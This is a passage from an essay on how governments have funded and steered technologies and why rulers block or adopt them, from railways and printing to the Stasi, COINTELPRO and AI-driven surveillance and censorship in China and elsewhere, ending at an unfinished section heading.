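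The other difficulty is that nobody can observe what companies would have done without the state. Some kind of computer network would surely have appeared without ARPANET. IBM was selling its own networking system by the mid-1970s, and a commercial network called Telenet opened in 1975. But IBM designed its system mainly for IBM machines, and a company that owned the dominant network would have had good reason to keep rivals off it. The government's contribution may therefore have been to make the network open, which economists would count as a change in the technology's direction. In Japan, the researchers who spent ten years on logic machines would otherwise have worked on something else for their employers. The project's 50 billion yen cost doesn't include the value of that lost work.

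Better evidence comes from programmes that turned away applicants almost as good as the winners. In a 2017 paper, the economist Sabrina Howell used the US Department of Energy's rankings of small firms that applied for research grants to compare firms just above the funding cut-off with those just below it, which should be similar. She found that a first grant, of up to about $150,000, roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, and also led to more patents and revenue. The much larger second-stage grants did far less. Howell concluded that the first grants worked by paying for prototypes, and that the government's endorsement probably mattered little. Chinese investors seem to have cared more about government endorsement, perhaps because a firm's success there depends more on official favour.

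### Research, first purchases and commercial winners

Howell's results and ARPANET both support public funding for early research, when sums are small and companies see no product yet. Any particular project may still fail, but a failed grant costs little. Management also matters. ARPA gave a small office the money and the authority to choose projects, whereas Glushkov needed the agreement of ministries that stood to lose from his plan. Several US departments already share control over AI, so a large government AI programme there could run into a similar problem.

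The record is also fairly good for governments that buy the first version of a product for their own use. In 1962 the American military bought essentially all of the industry's integrated circuits, at an average price of $50, according to the economist John Tilton's figures. By 1968 the price was $2.33 and the military's share was 37%, because companies had learned to make chips cheaply enough for other customers. As with the submarine reactor and the Chinese police contracts, the buyer needed the product to work and could tell when it didn't.

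Government buying goes wrong when officials use it to choose between competing products that other people will have to use. In 1990 the American government began requiring federal agencies to buy equipment that followed OSI, an international set of networking standards that was supposed to replace TCP/IP, which the government had itself funded. Agencies and companies kept using TCP/IP because it already worked, and the government dropped the requirement in 1995. Even a successful purchase can influence a technology beyond what the buyer intended, as the Navy's did with power stations.

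The evidence for government steering is weakest where officials choose which commercial technology will win. Examples include the Fifth Generation and the Clinch River reactor in Tennessee, a government project to build a power station that would produce more fuel than it used. The reactor made sense in the early 1970s, when officials expected uranium to run short. Uranium turned out to be plentiful, but Congress kept paying until 1983 and spent about $1.7 billion on a plant that never opened. In a 1991 study of six large American programmes for commercial technology, Linda Cohen and Roger Noll judged only one, on communications satellites, to have been clearly worth the money. They found that politicians protect a programme once enough jobs in their districts depend on it, a problem that better forecasts wouldn't solve.

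Catching up may be an exception, since a government that is behind can see what it needs to copy. Japan's chip project was an effort to catch up, and so is much of what China has done in AI. These cases offer less guidance to the United States, whose companies are already at the frontier. The Chinese venture funds are the most serious attempt yet to pick winners in AI, but they aren't evidence for either side until someone can compare their returns with their cost.

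The record of earlier technologies supports government grants for neglected AI research, such as interpretability, and government purchases of AI tools that public hospitals would use every day. A single national AI project of the kind Aschenbrenner predicted would require officials to choose one design and a few suppliers while the technology is still changing, which is what they have done worst. The Manhattan Project succeeded, and it hedged by pursuing several ways of making bomb material at once, but it had a single customer that wanted one product and cared little about the cost.

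## What rulers afraid of losing power did with earlier technologies

The Soviet finance minister who resisted a national computer network was protecting his ministry. Some rulers have resisted technologies because they feared for their hold on the whole country. This is harder to understand, because a technology that makes a country richer also gives its ruler more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, explain it by what they call the political replacement effect. An innovation can raise the chance that somebody replaces the people in power, and a ruler who has lost office collects no taxes. (James Robinson is a political scientist who later shared a Nobel prize in economics with Acemoglu.)

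They suggest several ways this could happen. A new technology may enrich a ruler's rivals, as factories enriched manufacturers in nineteenth-century Europe. It may also cause unrest in new places. Suppose a king has 100 soldiers and knows that only two of his ten provinces are likely to rebel. He can send 50 soldiers to each of those two. If industry unsettles the country so that any province might rebel, he can send only 10 to each. Or the ruler may hold power because he manages the country well as it is, for example by keeping landed nobles content, and that skill may be worth little in a country of factory towns.

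The people who would gain from a new technology could in principle pay the ruler to accept it, but once he had lost power, nobody could make them keep paying. A ruler who expects to stay in power doesn't need their promise to pay, because he can tax the gains himself. Acemoglu and Robinson therefore think losing power matters more to a ruling group than losing money. British landowners, for example, put up with industrialisation although it reduced the value of their land.

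### The ruler's calculation

A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows which rulers have reason to block an innovation. The published model is more elaborate. Suppose a ruler's income from holding power, which economists call rents, is 100 without the innovation and 130 with it. He multiplies each amount by his chance of staying in power in that case and chooses the option with the larger result.

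| Ruler's position | Chance of survival without the innovation | Chance with it | Expected rents without it | Expected rents with it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited competition, but a real threat | 0.9 | 0.6 | 90 | 78 | Block |
| Almost completely secure | 0.99 | 0.95 | 99 | 123.5 | Adopt |
| Fierce competition | 0.5 | 0.48 | 50 | 62.4 | Adopt |

The secure ruler risks little by adopting the innovation. The ruler who faces fierce competition may well lose power anyway, so blocking it would barely help him. The ruler in the first row has a position worth keeping and could easily lose it. He would accept some extra risk for higher rents, but he blocks the innovation if it cuts his chance of staying in power below about 0.69. Any ruler would adopt a technology that raised both his rents and his chance of staying in power.

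In the published model, citizens decide in each period whether to replace the ruler, after seeing how costly the upheaval would be. The ruler adopts the innovation when

α × P[½ + m] ≥ P[½ + g·m − (α − 1)]

Here α is output with the innovation divided by output without it, and m is the ruler's advantage over challengers. g, which is at least 1, measures how much of that advantage the innovation would destroy. P keeps each chance of survival between 0 and 1. The left side is the ruler's chance of survival if he adopts the innovation, multiplied by the gain in output, and the right side is his chance of survival if he refuses. The term α − 1 lowers the chance of survival for a ruler who refuses, because citizens know that his successor would adopt the innovation.

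Suppose the innovation raises output by 10% and g is 2. A ruler with an advantage of 0.05 has a 0.55 chance of survival if he adopts and 0.50 if he refuses, so he adopts. With an advantage of 0.2, his chance is 0.70 if he adopts and 0.80 if he refuses. He blocks the innovation, because 1.1 times 0.70 is 0.77, which is less than 0.80. With an advantage of 0.5, he keeps power either way, so he adopts. Fierce competition therefore does more to prevent blocking in the published model than in the table, because a ruler with little advantage is more likely to lose power if he refuses. If the innovation raised output by 30%, the ruler with an advantage of 0.2 would also adopt it.

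A ruler with more to lose from leaving office may block a technology he would otherwise adopt. Suppose an innovation would cut his chance of staying in power from 0.9 to 0.75 but raise his income from office from 100 to 130. His expected income would rise from 90 to 97.5, so he would adopt it. If his office also brought him 100 in feudal dues, which industry doesn't increase, his expected income would fall from 180 to 172.5, so he would block it. Constitutions that limit what rulers can take for themselves therefore make blocking less likely. An educated workforce also does, because it raises what the ruler gains from industry.

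Foreign threats can lead a ruler to adopt an innovation he would otherwise block. The ruler in the earlier example blocks because he expects rents of 90 from blocking and 78 from adopting. If a more advanced neighbour had a 30% chance of conquering his country after he blocked and a 5% chance after he adopted, his expected rents would be 63 from blocking and 74.1 from adopting. He would then adopt the innovation, though he still thinks it dangerous.

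### Railways and factories

Acemoglu and Robinson tested these ideas against the history of industrialisation, using the historian Paul Bairoch's estimates of industrial output per person. In the table, Britain's level in 1900 is 100.

| Country | 1800 | 1860 | 1913 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 16 | 64 | 115 |
| Germany | 8 | 15 | 85 |
| Austria-Hungary | 7 | 11 | 32 |
| Russia | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Japan | 7 | 7 | 20 |

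In Austria, Emperor Francis I and his officials feared that factories would create a working class with revolutionary ideas. Francis refused to approve a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". After the revolution of 1848, the government freed the peasants from feudal obligations and began to promote industry.

Acemoglu and Robinson say that Austria's first railway had to wait until Emperor Francis died in 1835, but that is true only of steam railways, since he licensed a horse-drawn line between Budweis and Linz in 1824. They add that his successors kept to his policies, although the state began building main lines itself in the 1840s. They also say historians agree that state opposition was the main reason for Austria-Hungary's slow growth. But the economic historians David Good and John Komlos have described fairly steady growth from early in the nineteenth century,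 which leaves less slow growth to attribute to the emperor's fears.

Count Kankrin, finance minister under Tsar Nicholas I of Russia, opposed railways because they encouraged "frequent and useless travel, thus fostering the restless spirit of our age", according to Acemoglu and Robinson's 2002 version of *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*. Between 1825 and 1855 the country opened a short line outside St Petersburg, another from Warsaw towards Austria, and the long line from St Petersburg to Moscow, although the paper says Russia built only one. Nicholas, who was thinking about his troops, approved the Moscow line in 1842 against the advice of most of his ministers. Franz Anton von Gerstner, the engineer who built the first line, had told him that railways would have let the army crush the Polish rising of 1830 within weeks.

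Russia's treatment of factories is better evidence of rulers blocking technology. In 1849, a year after the revolutions elsewhere in Europe, the government barred new cotton and wool spinning mills from Moscow. After Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856, Alexander II changed course, began a large programme of railway building and freed the serfs. This fits the argument that rulers are less likely to block technology when they face a foreign threat. The earlier fears were also justified. In October 1905 a strike that began among railway workers spread across the country and forced Nicholas II to promise an elected parliament. But in December the government moved a guards regiment by train from St Petersburg to put down an armed rising in Moscow.

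Acemoglu and Robinson think that British and German elites accepted industry because they felt their power was safe. Britain's aristocracy controlled the House of Lords and gave up power slowly, extending the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. In a footnote to the 2002 version of their paper, they ask why the aristocrats, who did eventually lose power, didn't foresee this and block industry. The slow pace of change may explain this, since few landowners in 1820 would have worried much about their grandchildren's seats in government.

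Prussia's landowners, the Junkers, at first opposed factories in the eastern provinces for fear of socialism, and the Prussian state was suspicious of early railways. Attitudes softened from the 1850s, and the Junkers later formed an alliance with heavy industry, known as "iron and rye", which won protective tariffs for both in 1879. German industry had begun to grow quickly decades earlier, so this alliance can't explain why the growth started.

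Nobody measured how secure each ruling group felt before it made its choice, so a historian who knows which countries industrialised can easily find signs that their rulers were secure. Coal fields in Britain and the Ruhr would also explain some of the pattern. Acemoglu and Robinson call their interpretations "necessarily speculative" and say the theory still needs proper statistical tests. Direct evidence of rulers' motives, such as Francis's refusal, is stronger than the comparison of growth rates.

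The United States is their example of fierce political competition. Most northern states had given all white men the vote by the 1820s, and politicians who wanted to win elections supported tariffs for industry and subsidies for transport.

Rulers can also change their odds of staying in power, as Japan's did in the nineteenth century. The Tokugawa shogunate, a military government allied with large landowners, had banned almost all overseas trade. After an American fleet arrived in 1853 it had to open the country, and its opponents overthrew it in 1868. The new rulers built railways and factories, but they also abolished the powers of the regional lords, left much of industry to a few families close to the government, and wrote a constitution on Prussian lines that kept the oligarchy in control. In terms of the table, they adopted the innovation and worked to keep their chance of survival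 near 0.95, so a government that welcomes a new technology may still be afraid of it.

### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

Printing in the Ottoman Empire has long been a standard example of a blocked technology. In the usual story, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in 1485 and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Jews, Armenians and Greeks ran presses in Istanbul, but Muslims had none there until Ibrahim Müteferrika opened one in 1727, nearly three centuries after Gutenberg. The story fits the theory that rulers block technologies that threaten their power, since print could have weakened the religious scholars whose support the sultans needed and helped critics reach more readers.

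The Ottoman sultans may never have banned printing. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe, which Ottomans took up in the nineteenth century and historians came to accept as fact in the twentieth. In a passage quoted in a 2023 Marginal Revolution post of the same name, Schwartz argues that the surviving sources don't support a ban and that the claim grew out of Europeans' attempts to explain what they saw as Ottoman inadequacy. A decree could still have been lost, but the burden of proof is now on people who believe there was one.

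Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, lists opposition from scribes, a weak market for printed books and the difficulty of printing Arabic script as explanations for the delay, alongside the sultans' decrees. Arabic letters join together and change shape depending on their position in a word, so a printer needed far more pieces of type than for Latin letters. Lithography, which could reproduce a handwritten page from a flat stone, largely removed this difficulty, but it was not invented until the 1790s.

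Events after 1727 also suggest that a ban was not the main obstacle. Sultan Ahmed III supported Müteferrika, and his decree listed as many as ten benefits of printing, according to Ayalon's *The Arabic Print Revolution*. Yet Müteferrika printed only 17 titles, and printing in the empire's Turkish- and Arabic-speaking lands didn't begin in earnest until the following century. However, Muslims could not print religious texts in Arabic script until after 1800, according to *Early Muslim Printing*, a master's thesis that otherwise rejects the idea that Islam was a barrier to printing. Because this rule kept the most important books in the hands of scribes and scholars, it is better evidence that rulers blocked printing than the decrees of 1485 and 1515.

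The sultans had reason to fear change. Selim III began reforming the army and the public finances in 1792, and in 1807 the janissaries (the old standing infantry) and the religious authorities deposed him. Acemoglu and Robinson use this episode in their 2002 version to explain how a ruler who seemed all-powerful could belong in the first row of the table. Mahmud II broke up the janissaries in 1826 and founded an official newspaper five years later.

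### Radio in Germany

Radio and surveillance are harder to fit into the published model, because it assumes that an innovation never strengthens a ruler against his challengers. If the model allowed this, by letting g fall below 1, every ruler in it would adopt the innovation, since it would raise both output and his chance of survival. Researchers can use the German case to check whether radio strengthened whoever controlled it, because control changed hands almost overnight.

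The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy after the First World War, supervised broadcasting closely, and in 1929 its government introduced political news that favoured its own side. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared the growth of the Nazi vote in areas with better and worse radio access. Signal strength depends largely on hills and the distance to a transmitter, which listeners don't choose. Comparing listeners with non-listeners would have been misleading, because people who could afford a radio differed from those who couldn't.

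Nazi support at first grew more slowly in areas with access to radio. The broadcasts didn't offset the effect of the Depression, and the party's national vote share still rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his government used radio heavily for its own propaganda before the election on 5 March. Adena and colleagues found that the effect of radio reversed within this five-week campaign. The party's national share rose from 33.1% in November 1932 to 43.9% in March 1933. Radio can't account for all of that rise, because the police and Nazi storm troopers were arresting and beating opponents at the same time.

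As the Nazis consolidated their rule, radio helped them recruit party members. Later it incited anti-Semitic acts and led ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The broadcasts worked best where anti-Semitism had long been strong and had the opposite effect where it had historically been weak. The historian Ian Kershaw similarly argued from other evidence in the 1980s that Nazi propaganda succeeded mainly when it built on what people already believed. A ruler who controls broadcasting can mobilise his supporters, but he may put other people off.

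The Nazi government eagerly promoted radio but restricted what people could hear. In 1933 it had manufacturers produce a cheap set, the "people's receiver", for 76 marks, and when war began in 1939 it made listening to foreign stations a crime. Hitler didn't have to win over or shut down many independent broadcasters, because the previous government had brought the regional stations under firmer central control in 1932. Weimar ministers had used their influence over radio against a party that wanted to abolish democracy, but they couldn't ensure that only democrats would inherit that influence.

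### The East German secret police

East Germany's communist rulers relied on surveillance to an extent few governments have matched. By 1989 the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in a country of 16 million, roughly twice as many as in the early 1970s. It opened letters and tapped telephones, but much of its information came from ordinary citizens who reported on colleagues, friends and sometimes relatives. Historians usually put the number of these informants in 1989 at between 170,000 and 190,000, though Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk argued in 2013 that it was closer to 110,000.

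*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) examines how Stasi surveillance affected the places with the most informers. The Stasi might have recruited more informers in towns that were already poor or discontented, so a simple comparison could confuse cause and effect. Because the Stasi's district offices differed in how heavily they recruited, the economists could instead compare nearby places on opposite sides of a district border.

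More spying in East Germany led to lasting damage. After Germany reunified in 1990, people in the more heavily watched places trusted one another and public institutions less. They also earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to work for themselves. An earlier version of the study (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2016), which used the number of informers per county in the 1980s, also found that more people moved away from the more heavily watched counties during the 1990s and 2000s.

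The border comparison handles the problem of cause and effect well, but it measures only differences between places. If the Stasi also made people more cautious across the whole country, the total harm was greater than the comparison can show. The study measures incomes after the regime had fallen, so it doesn't directly show how much the spying hurt East Germany's rulers.

A ruler might choose surveillance even knowing that it would make the country poorer. In a simplified calculation like the earlier one, suppose that spying reduces the ruler's rents from 100 to 90 but raises the chance of staying in power from 0.7 to 0.9. Expected rents then rise from 70 to 81. Francis I also acted to protect his hold on power when he refused steam railways, though they would have made his country richer.

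It is less certain that the Stasi helped the regime survive. Soviet troops put down an uprising in 1953. In 1989 Moscow would not send them again, and the government fell even though the Stasi was close to its largest size. In between, the Stasi may have prevented smaller challenges by arresting dissidents or turning them against each other. Lichter and colleagues can't settle this by comparing counties, because all the counties were in the same state and its government fell everywhere at once.

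### COINTELPRO

Although political competition gives leaders a reason to adopt technology that makes voters richer, it does not discourage them from using secret methods to weaken rivals. Between 1956 and 1971 the FBI, the main US federal police agency, ran covert programmes called COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program". They first targeted the Communist Party and later the Ku Klux Klan, Black nationalist and civil rights organisations, and student opponents of the Vietnam War.

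The agents also wrote anonymous letters to break up marriages, tried to get people dismissed from their jobs, and spread false rumours that loyal members were informers. A Senate committee later counted 2,370 such operations. In a related campaign against Martin Luther King, the FBI bugged his hotel rooms and in 1964 sent him recordings with an anonymous letter, which he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

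How much of this counts as entrenchment is debatable. J. Edgar Hoover, who had run the FBI since 1924, chose many of the targets himself, and most of them had no chance of winning an election. But some of the FBI's political work helped incumbents. At the Democratic convention in August 1964, an FBI squad reported to President Johnson's staff on the Mississippi Freedom Democratic Party, a mostly Black group whose challenge to the state's all-white delegation threatened to spoil the event for him. The Senate committee found that administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, had used the intelligence agencies for political purposes.

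Activists exposed COINTELPRO through a burglary. On the night of 8 March 1971, eight of them broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and took more than 1,000 documents, which they copied and mailed to newspapers and members of Congress. The attorney general asked the Washington Post not to publish them, but it did. Hoover ended the programmes in April. One of the stolen papers carried the word "COINTELPRO", which nobody outside the government understood. Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to find out what it meant, and obtained the first documents about the programme in December 1973.

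The Senate committee led by Frank Church began its investigation in 1975. The following year, Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that tied FBI investigations of domestic groups more closely to evidence of crime, and Congress limited future FBI directors to a single ten-year term. In 1978, Congress required the government to get approval from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States to gather foreign intelligence.

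These curbs depended on several independent institutions, but none of them could act until somebody revealed the programme. Nobody inside the FBI did so in fifteen years. If the burglars had picked a better-guarded office, the secrecy might have lasted much longer. Computer files are easier to copy than paper ones, which helps leakers, but an agency can also log everyone who opens them.

The restrictions weakened after the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the public a new reason to be afraid. The Justice Department loosened the FBI's guidelines, and President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps on some international calls and emails without the special court's approval. The New York Times revealed the wiretaps in December 2005, after holding the story for a year at the administration's request. In 2008 Congress passed a law that allowed much of this surveillance to continue.

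## What is known about governments using AI for political control

The FBI ran COINTELPRO with typewriters, hidden microphones and informers. Software can now do part of that work, and the most careful measurements of its effects come from China.

### Face recognition and unrest in China

*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, examines whether Chinese police bought face recognition in response to unrest, whether the technology reduced later unrest, and whether the purchases helped the companies that sold it. Most of its records run from 2013 to 2020, so they cover surveillance before chatbots.

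"AI-tocracy", a study of face recognition in China, uses 9,267 episodes of local unrest from GDELT, a database that software compiles from news reports. It also uses a finance ministry database of nearly 3 million government contracts, including 28,023 that police and other security agencies signed with face-recognition companies. In one of these, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people, close to the population of the whole province. The study also counts the new software that 7,837 face-recognition companies registered with the government.

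When unrest in a prefecture (a city and its surroundings) rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure varies), police purchases of face recognition software rose by about 0.2 of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, and the effect faded after one quarter, which suggests that the police were reacting to the unrest. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of new recruits had desk jobs.

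An economic boom might cause both protests and police spending, so a link between the two doesn't prove that one caused the other. The economists used the weather to deal with this. When people in several Chinese cities protest on the same day, a thunderstorm in another city can change whether anyone there joins in. Storms don't depend on the police budget, so unrest that varies with the weather is close to a natural experiment. A statistical procedure chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations, and the strongest was thunder on a day of unrest elsewhere. When the economists used only the unrest that the weather predicted, the effect on purchases was larger, at about 0.35 to 0.38. Bad weather could also have affected purchases by hurting the local economy, but allowing for local income and government revenue hardly changed the result.

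It is harder to tell whether the systems worked, because the police bought them where there was already unrest. The economists therefore measured how much unrest rose in weather that favours it. The rise was about a quarter smaller in prefectures whose stock of police face recognition was one standard deviation above average. Cameras without the software had no such effect, but cameras and software together cut the rise by half or more. AI that other public bodies such as hospitals and schools bought made no clear difference, so the result probably isn't due to better-run cities buying more technology.

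This is the most important estimate in the study and the least certain. The basic version is statistically significant only at the 10% level, meaning that if the systems did nothing, chance alone could produce a result at least this large up to one time in ten. Versions that adjust for population are significant at the 5% level. In average weather, having more face recognition made almost no difference to unrest, so the systems seem to have limited outbreaks without reducing unrest in general. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors its press. If a city that watched its people closely also kept protests out of the news, its systems would look more effective than they were. The economists reply that censors have mostly left reports of local unrest alone, and that the results are similar for protests, public demands and threats, which differ in political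 sensitivity.

Companies that won a police contract in a restive prefecture released about ten more software products within two years, an increase of 48.6%, and about half of the extra products were for commercial customers. Their chance of starting to export tripled, though only 1% of these companies exported anything between 2014 and 2021. Contracts with other public bodies in equally restive places generally raised the winners' output less, which suggests that the police work itself contributed to the increase.

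Some economists use the term "AI-tocracy" for a possible loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI products, the purchases help companies improve them, and the better products help police handle the next protest. Rulers may block technology that threatens their hold on power, which is known as the political replacement effect, but they have no such reason to block technology that helps keep them in office.

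Beraja and colleagues argue that AI supplies part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, and that the state's demand accounts for part of the AI industry's rise. They don't claim that China's political stability comes mainly from AI, at least so far, or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression. They also can't tell whether face recognition drew engineers away from other kinds of AI.

### Six systems under six governments

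Elected governments also buy these tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems from six countries. Each system had to have credible evidence that it used machine learning or similar statistics, a purpose such as surveillance or predictive policing, and enough public information in English. The countries were chosen to score differently on two democracy indexes. The sources include audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism.

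| System | Who built it | What it does | What makes abuse easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras, United States | A private company | Record the number plates of passing cars | Private owners share data informally with police |
| Face recognition vans, United Kingdom | NEC, a Japanese company, supplies the software | Compare passers-by with police watchlists | Few rules, and procedures that vary between deployments |
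| SlimmeCheck, Netherlands | The city of Amsterdam | Flagged welfare applications for investigation | Wrongly flagged foreign nationals more often |
| Lavender, Israel | The military's Unit 8200 | Recommended people in Gaza as military targets | Loose criteria and hurried human checks |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform, China | Xinjiang's police, with private companies | Combines personal data to pick out supposed security threats | Explicit targeting of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority |
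| Sfera, Russia | The state and private companies together | Takes metro fares by face recognition | Security agencies are exempt from the biometric data law |

Several of these systems became more dangerous when officials connected them to records people had provided for other purposes. The Xinjiang platform draws on medical, utility and location data, and officials can record that a resident has donated to a mosque. Moscow introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 it had helped police detain 141 residents for taking part in protests. Some past protesters also reported that police arrested them shortly before major holidays, when no new protest had begun.

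Human checks can be mostly a formality. The Israeli military says that analysts verify whether Lavender's targets meet the criteria of international law. Investigative reporters found that analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, to confirm that it was male, although about 10% of the identifications were wrong. American police have to enter a reason when they search Flock's records, but many enter reasons too vague to audit.

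Abuse didn't require the most advanced AI. Xinjiang's cameras used sophisticated computer vision, but according to investigators, simple rules determined whom the police detained.

Sania and colleagues expected the features that make abuse easier to vary greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found that they did not line up with the type of government. They studied only those features and left the ones that prevent abuse for later work. In Amsterdam, auditors found bias in SlimmeCheck, tests showed that it did worse than the city's existing process, and officials scrapped it. Xinjiang's government published no results from its pilot, and its platform has kept growing. The sample of six well-documented systems, several of them notorious, also can't show how common abuse is. Lavender selected targets in a war, so it is weak evidence about how governments stay in power at home.

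The Flock network complicates Thierer's argument that many separate owners make political control harder. Flock's cameras operate in more than 6,000 American cities for police forces, businesses and housing associations, which makes the network harder to dismantle. No single body is responsible for it, and Flock can't detect when users abuse it. Informal sharing of private owners' records also gives federal agencies a way around state laws.

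### Language models as censors and assistants

Governments can use face recognition to identify who was in a public square. They can also use language models to analyze what those people write and to answer their questions in ways that favor the government.

*The Party's AI* (2025) describes how China uses language models to automate censorship, improve surveillance and suppress dissent before it spreads. The report is by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian government. ASPI researchers tested Chinese models on 200 images and found that they censored politically sensitive pictures as well as text, according to StratNews Global's *China Turns AI Into Global Control Machinery*. Other Chinese systems already scan and delete online posts within seconds.

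Censorship can enter a model at several stages. Developers may train it on censored text, adjust it afterwards to follow official positions, or filter its answers as it produces them. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, warns that these limits could reach users far beyond China, because anyone can download the model. Downloaded copies keep the effects of training but not the filters on the company's own website.

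Other governments want to shape models too. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) lists reported efforts in Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran. It adds that the Trump administration has pressed American companies to change their models, for example by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. This pressure is much milder than Chinese law, which requires companies to follow the party's line. The paper's main concern, which applies to both countries, is that censors can reuse techniques from alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers intend. For example, a method that teaches a model to refuse to help build a bomb can also teach it to refuse to discuss a massacre.

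Governments also use AI to read public opinion and produce propaganda. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) collects reports that Russia's Oculus project filters online text and monitors people who share restricted material, that Iranian agencies have used software to estimate public attitudes, and that Venezuela may have spread newscasts with synthetic presenters. It also cites an operation that OpenAI named Peer Review. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably in China, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help edit sales material and fix code for a tool they said monitored Western social media for calls to protest against China. OpenAI couldn't verify that the tool did this.

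These accounts show that governments and their contractors are trying language models, but they don't include estimates of whether the models reduced dissent. The evidence that AI reduces dissent still comes from face recognition.

### Sales abroad

*Chinese Surveillance and AI*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), quotes a summary of ASPI's report that calls China the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology. In a 2019 survey for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Steven Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies supplied 32.

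*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest at home. Imports of AI from the United States showed no such pattern. Imports from China also coincided with weakening political institutions in the buying countries. The imports may not have caused the weakening, though, since a government already undermining its courts and press has more reason to buy surveillance technology.

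Exported systems don't always work as well as the seller claims. Huawei said that crime fell by 46% in 2015 in the parts of Kenya that its cameras covered. Jonathan Hillman and Maesea McCalpin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found from Kenyan police figures that crime fell by less than that in Nairobi that year and rose in Mombasa. By 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the cameras were installed.

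### Bad data and idle equipment

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, expect AI to mislead autocrats. Democratic governments can learn from elections, a free press and open protest that a policy is failing. Autocrats frighten people into silence, so they have to guess whether their policies are working, and their subordinates have good reason to report favorable figures. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Wuhan's government kept announcing no new cases until important local political meetings had ended. Software trained on such reports will repeat their errors and make them look objective.

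AI that police use to look for dissidents can also reinforce the biases in past arrests. Suppose a city has two districts with 1,000 government critics in each, and 50 officers who each arrest one critic a year. Out of habit, the police chief sends 40 officers to the first district and 10 to the second. A system that learns from the arrest records will rate the first district as four times as disloyal as the second and recommend the same split. The next year's arrests will seem to confirm the rating. In a democracy, residents of the first district could complain with some chance of success, but under an autocrat few would dare.

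The essay offers examples but no measurements. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of the idea in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, using data on censorship in China. He found that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression before, because people who fear punishment hide their views, which leaves less for a system to learn from. Accuracy dropped further in crises, when people started to say what they thought. More data of the same kind didn't easily fix this, though data from freer countries helped.

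The objection is strongest against systems that estimate what people think. Face recognition doesn't depend on honest answers. Even so, people who expect to be recognised may stay at home, and the police then learn who is willing to protest but little about how many others agree with them. A ruler could therefore face fewer protests but have less warning of a large one.

Governments also buy equipment that does little for them. In the Chinese data, cameras without recognition software didn't reduce unrest. Farrell and colleagues point out that China's social credit system is messier than the all-seeing system Western commentators often describe, and closer to American credit reporting. The political scientist Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the Communist Party's surveillance still depends mainly on people, and estimates that around 1% of the population acts as informants.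 It is hard to establish how much of the technology sits unused, because procurement records show only what an agency ordered and no police force has an interest in publishing the figure.

### Watching people and staying in power

East Germany's government fell despite watching its people closely. Few researchers have tested whether digital tools make rulers more likely to stay in power. In a 2020 article, the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright compared 91 dictatorships between 2000 and 2017. Of the 91, 37 collapsed, and the survivors had on average used significantly more digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. Most of that repression involved no AI. Governments that are secure for other reasons may also have more money and staff for such tools, so the comparison can't show whether digital repression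 helped them survive.

Xu Xu, another political scientist, has proposed that a ruler who can identify his opponents through surveillance can punish those few and spend less on keeping everyone else content. Xu studied the spread of the Golden Shield, a police surveillance network, across Chinese counties. He found in 2021 that local governments with the network spent more on security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods.

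There is even less evidence for elected governments. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in November 2025 that American police had searched Flock's network for protesters and activists. Such searches could discourage opposition, but they aren't evidence that any officeholder won an election because of them.

In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. China had more surveillance cameras than any other country, but they didn't prevent the protests. Police traced many participants afterwards, partly through their phones, and the demonstrations ended within days. The government also dropped most of its Covid restrictions the following month, so repression alone doesn't explain the calm that followed.

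Sheikh Hasina's government in Bangladesh had spent heavily on monitoring phones and the internet. In August 2024, after weeks of student-led protests, the army told her that its soldiers would not enforce her curfew, and she fled the country.

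## Whether AI could free rulers from needing people's cooperation

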